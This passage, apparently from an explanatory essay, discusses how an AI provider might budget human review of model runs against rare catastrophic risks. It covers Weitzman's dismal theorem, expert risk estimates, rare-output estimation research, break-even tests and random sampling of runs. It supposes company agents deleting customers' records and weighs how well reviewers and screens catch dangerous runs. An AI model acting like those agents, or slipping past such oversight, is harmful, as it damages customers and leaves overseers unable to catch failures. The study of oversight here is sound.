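The economist Martin Weitzman drew an extreme conclusion from this kind of uncertainty in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee people in the future one extra dollar. The answer depends on how poor those people might be, because a dollar matters more to the poor. Under one common assumption, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose income has fallen to a tenth, and each further tenfold fall multiplies its value by another 100.

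The average value of the extra dollar is its value in each possible future times that future's probability, summed over all futures. This sum is finite only if the probabilities eventually shrink by more than a hundredfold with each tenfold fall in income. Weitzman showed that they shrink too slowly when people have to infer from limited records how variable the future is, because the world might be much more variable than the records suggest. The average value of the dollar is then infinite, and people today should apparently give up almost everything to provide it. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

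William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as income approaches zero. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), capped that value and found that a thin-tailed distribution could then justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one, or more. He also pointed out that climate change is only one of several possible catastrophes, and society cannot spend all its income on each of them.

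The theorem also applies only to the first dollar people set aside. Once they have set aside something that is certain to survive, nobody's income can fall to zero, so the next dollar has a finite value.

These replies defeat the idea that an overseer should spend without limit, but they leave the practical problem, which Weitzman also stressed. An analyst can always get a finite answer by capping the worst loss or the value of avoiding it. That answer depends on the cap, though, and there is little evidence about where to set it.

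### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A finite loss can also take up nearly the whole budget. Suppose someone at the invented provider suggests that everyday chat has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a chain of events that costs $1,000 trillion. That adds $1 billion a year to an expected loss of $21 million, so if the provider divided its budget in proportion to expected loss, 98% would go to this one scenario. If the chance were one in a billion, the share would be about 5%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

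A provider could ignore any disaster below some probability, such as one in a million a year, but it should apply that cut-off to the total probability for each kind of use. Otherwise, an analyst could get almost any risk below the cut-off by dividing it finely enough. A thousand separate routes to the same disaster, each with a chance of one in 2 million, add up to one in 2,000.

It helps more to ask what a review would prevent. If nobody can describe how the chain of events would start or how it would appear in a transcript, reviewers can't recognise it, and an hour spent looking for it prevents almost nothing, however large the loss. The specialist research service is a better candidate for review because reviewers know roughly what a request for help with a weapon looks like. Its chance of a disaster isn't tiny either, at 0.1% a year or about 3% over 30 years.

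### Estimates from experts

Many specialists think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than that. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the risks if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%.

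People who accept these figures can justify attention to the worst cases without relying on tiny probabilities. But Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely within five years, though the categories overlap. The definition of catastrophe is also very broad, covering both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, which would equal $10 trillion at $10 million per death. An overseer dealing with a heavy-tailed risk would need to know which of these the experts had in mind.

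SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, breaks the question into smaller parts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), its researchers choose specific scenarios and estimate the harm in each one without AI. They then ask experts how that harm would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete particular test tasks. For cyberattacks,

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

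Suppose 100 criminal gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raised the number of gangs by 20%, attempts per gang by 25%, the success rate to 6% and the damage per success by 10%, the total would almost double. Errors also multiply, so if all four estimates were twice their true values, the estimated total would be 16 times too high.

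*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the effect by playing five different experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of the time increased the expected harm.

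Comparing human and simulated experts shows how easily estimates can leave out extreme outcomes. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates, which in two scenarios made AI seem to reduce harm. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts replacing wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average.

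Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They think the damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, but they did not model extreme losses separately. They also left out how defenders would respond, and their method does not cover entirely new kinds of attack.

Even the baseline estimate of harm can be very uncertain. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold for biological weapons.

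Flood modellers can compare their predictions with flood records, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are no such records for checking models of AI catastrophe. The paper drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who thought that many current models give only a lower bound on the risk because they cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen. A lower bound can be enough to justify a safeguard, but it cannot show that a system is safe, because the actual risk may be higher.

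Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on rankings may matter more than agreement on exact figures. Two models could give very different totals and still both rank monitoring research above monitoring chat in harm prevented. That shared ranking would help an overseer, who mostly needs to know where to spend the next hour. It would be weaker evidence if both models relied on the same few experts or assumptions.

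### Estimates that don't rely on experts

The Alignment Research Center is trying to calculate the probability of rare behaviour by analysing the network itself. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods on very small language models. The outputs they chose occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs, and each method was allowed only about 65,000 runs of the model. Searching for inputs that produced the output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both worked better than plain sampling.

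The best method also depends on which errors are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a new method for the same small models. It often did best when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An overseer looking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer the method that usually overestimates the risk.

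The center reported a clearer success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The method uses the network's weights to calculate how the distribution of possible inputs changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. With about as much computation as 5,700 ordinary samples, its estimates were off by less than 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. Taking 5,700 samples would almost always have missed events that rare.

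However, these were simple, untrained networks with random weights. Training creates patterns that the method doesn't track, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the work is a long way from frontier models. The center's plan also requires a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and when the center proposed the idea, it said it did not know how to build one.

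*Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former researcher at the center, raises a more basic difficulty. The chance that a model behaves catastrophically depends on what people write, so nobody can calculate it from the model's weights alone. Suppose a model does so only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the chance is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times as high.

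Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to link the chance of a catastrophe to something an overseer could watch. Perrier imagines a system with a control parameter, such as the computing power used for training or the intensity of attacks. There is no loss until the parameter crosses a critical value, at which point the system jumps to a harmful state. If every jump caused an enormous loss, the chance of an enormous loss would equal the chance of crossing the critical value.

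The argument depends mostly on that assumption. In Perrier's worked example, the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value, so a system just past that value would do little harm. Crossings would then be more common than catastrophes. Perrier uses no data, and an overseer would still have to find the right parameter and its critical value for a real system.

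### Deciding without an exact probability

Insurers often prepare for disasters without agreeing on how likely they are. Lloyd's of London, a market where many separate groups sell insurance, sets out realistic disaster scenarios, such as a hurricane hitting Miami. Each group has to estimate how much it would lose if the scenario happened.

An AI provider could do the same with its company agents. Suppose a faulty update makes them delete customers' records, reaching 100 companies an hour at a cost of $500,000 each. If the provider takes ten hours to stop the agents, all 1,000 companies are affected and the loss is $500 million. Stopping them within two hours would limit the loss to $100 million. The exercise shows the value of a fast response and may reveal that nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop the agents. But deciding how much to spend on preparing still requires at least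 a rough idea of the probability.

A range for the chance of harm is often enough to decide whether a review is worthwhile. Suppose the provider thinks each of its three estimates of that chance could be ten times too high or too low. A deep review that costs $1 and stops half the harm is worthwhile if the stake per run is above $2.

| Kind of use | Lowest stake per run | Highest stake per run | Is the $1 review worthwhile? |
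|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | $0.0001 | $0.01 | No, anywhere in the range |
| Company agents | $0.10 | $10 | Depends on the true chance |
| Specialist research | $10 | $1,000 | Yes, anywhere in the range |

The provider can decide about chat and research immediately. Better estimates would be most valuable for the agents, where they could change the decision.

A break-even test starts from the decision and works back to the probability:

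break-even chance = cost of the review ÷ (share of harm it stops × size of the loss).

For research, the break-even chance is $1 ÷ (0.5 × $10 billion), or 1 in 5 billion per run. The provider estimates the chance at 1 in 100 million, so the review would still pay for itself if that estimate were up to 50 times too high. People who disagree about the exact chance may still agree that it is above 1 in 5 billion.

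The test also helps someone who doubts the whole estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the provider's figure is right and a 95% chance that the service is harmless. The review then prevents an average of $2.50 in harm per run, still more than it costs.

The 50-fold margin leaves less room for error than it seems to, because the forecasts of rare model behaviour by Jones and colleagues were off by about that much on average. If an initial screen has already stopped half the harm, the margin falls to 25-fold. If reviewers catch only 5% of dangerous runs instead of half, it is only fivefold, even before counting the screen. The provider could at least plant attacks to measure how many its reviewers catch.

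### Disasters that nobody imagined

An overseer who focuses on rare disasters can also spend years guarding against the wrong thing while chat's measured harms go without review. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate a recent failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk compared with more common risks that get less attention. Experience may not correct this mistake, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether oversight prevented one or there was never any danger.

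Scenarios and break-even tests cover only disasters that someone has imagined. A provider can partly protect itself against others by reserving some review time for runs chosen at random, in proportion to use. If it reserved 100 of its 1,000 hours, reviewers could read 1,200 runs at five minutes each. They would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any problem that affects 1 run in 400, even if nobody had predicted it.

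Reviewers would need to look for anything that seems wrong in each run, because a checklist of known dangers would miss those its writers hadn't thought of. Random review also tests the provider's other safeguards, since the sample could include harmful runs that the screen passed. Hostile users couldn't avoid random review by learning which subjects the provider watches.

The reserve needn't be large.

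| Hours of random review | Runs read | Rarest problem with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 1 run in 100 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 1 run in 400 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 1 run in 4,000 |

Using all 1,000 hours instead of 100 would find problems ten times as rare, but would leave no time for targeted review. If research would otherwise get every hour, reserving 100 hours would reduce the number of research runs reviewers read from 12,000 to 10,800. That reduction seems reasonable for a chance to discover common failures that nobody had thought of.

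A sample in proportion to use would contain only about 12 agent runs, though, and probably no research runs. The provider should therefore add a small random sample from each of these services, since a new kind of failure there could do much more damage. Even then, reviewers would almost certainly miss a problem that affects one run in a million. Only the screen that checks every run could find a problem that rare, and only if it detected some sign of it.
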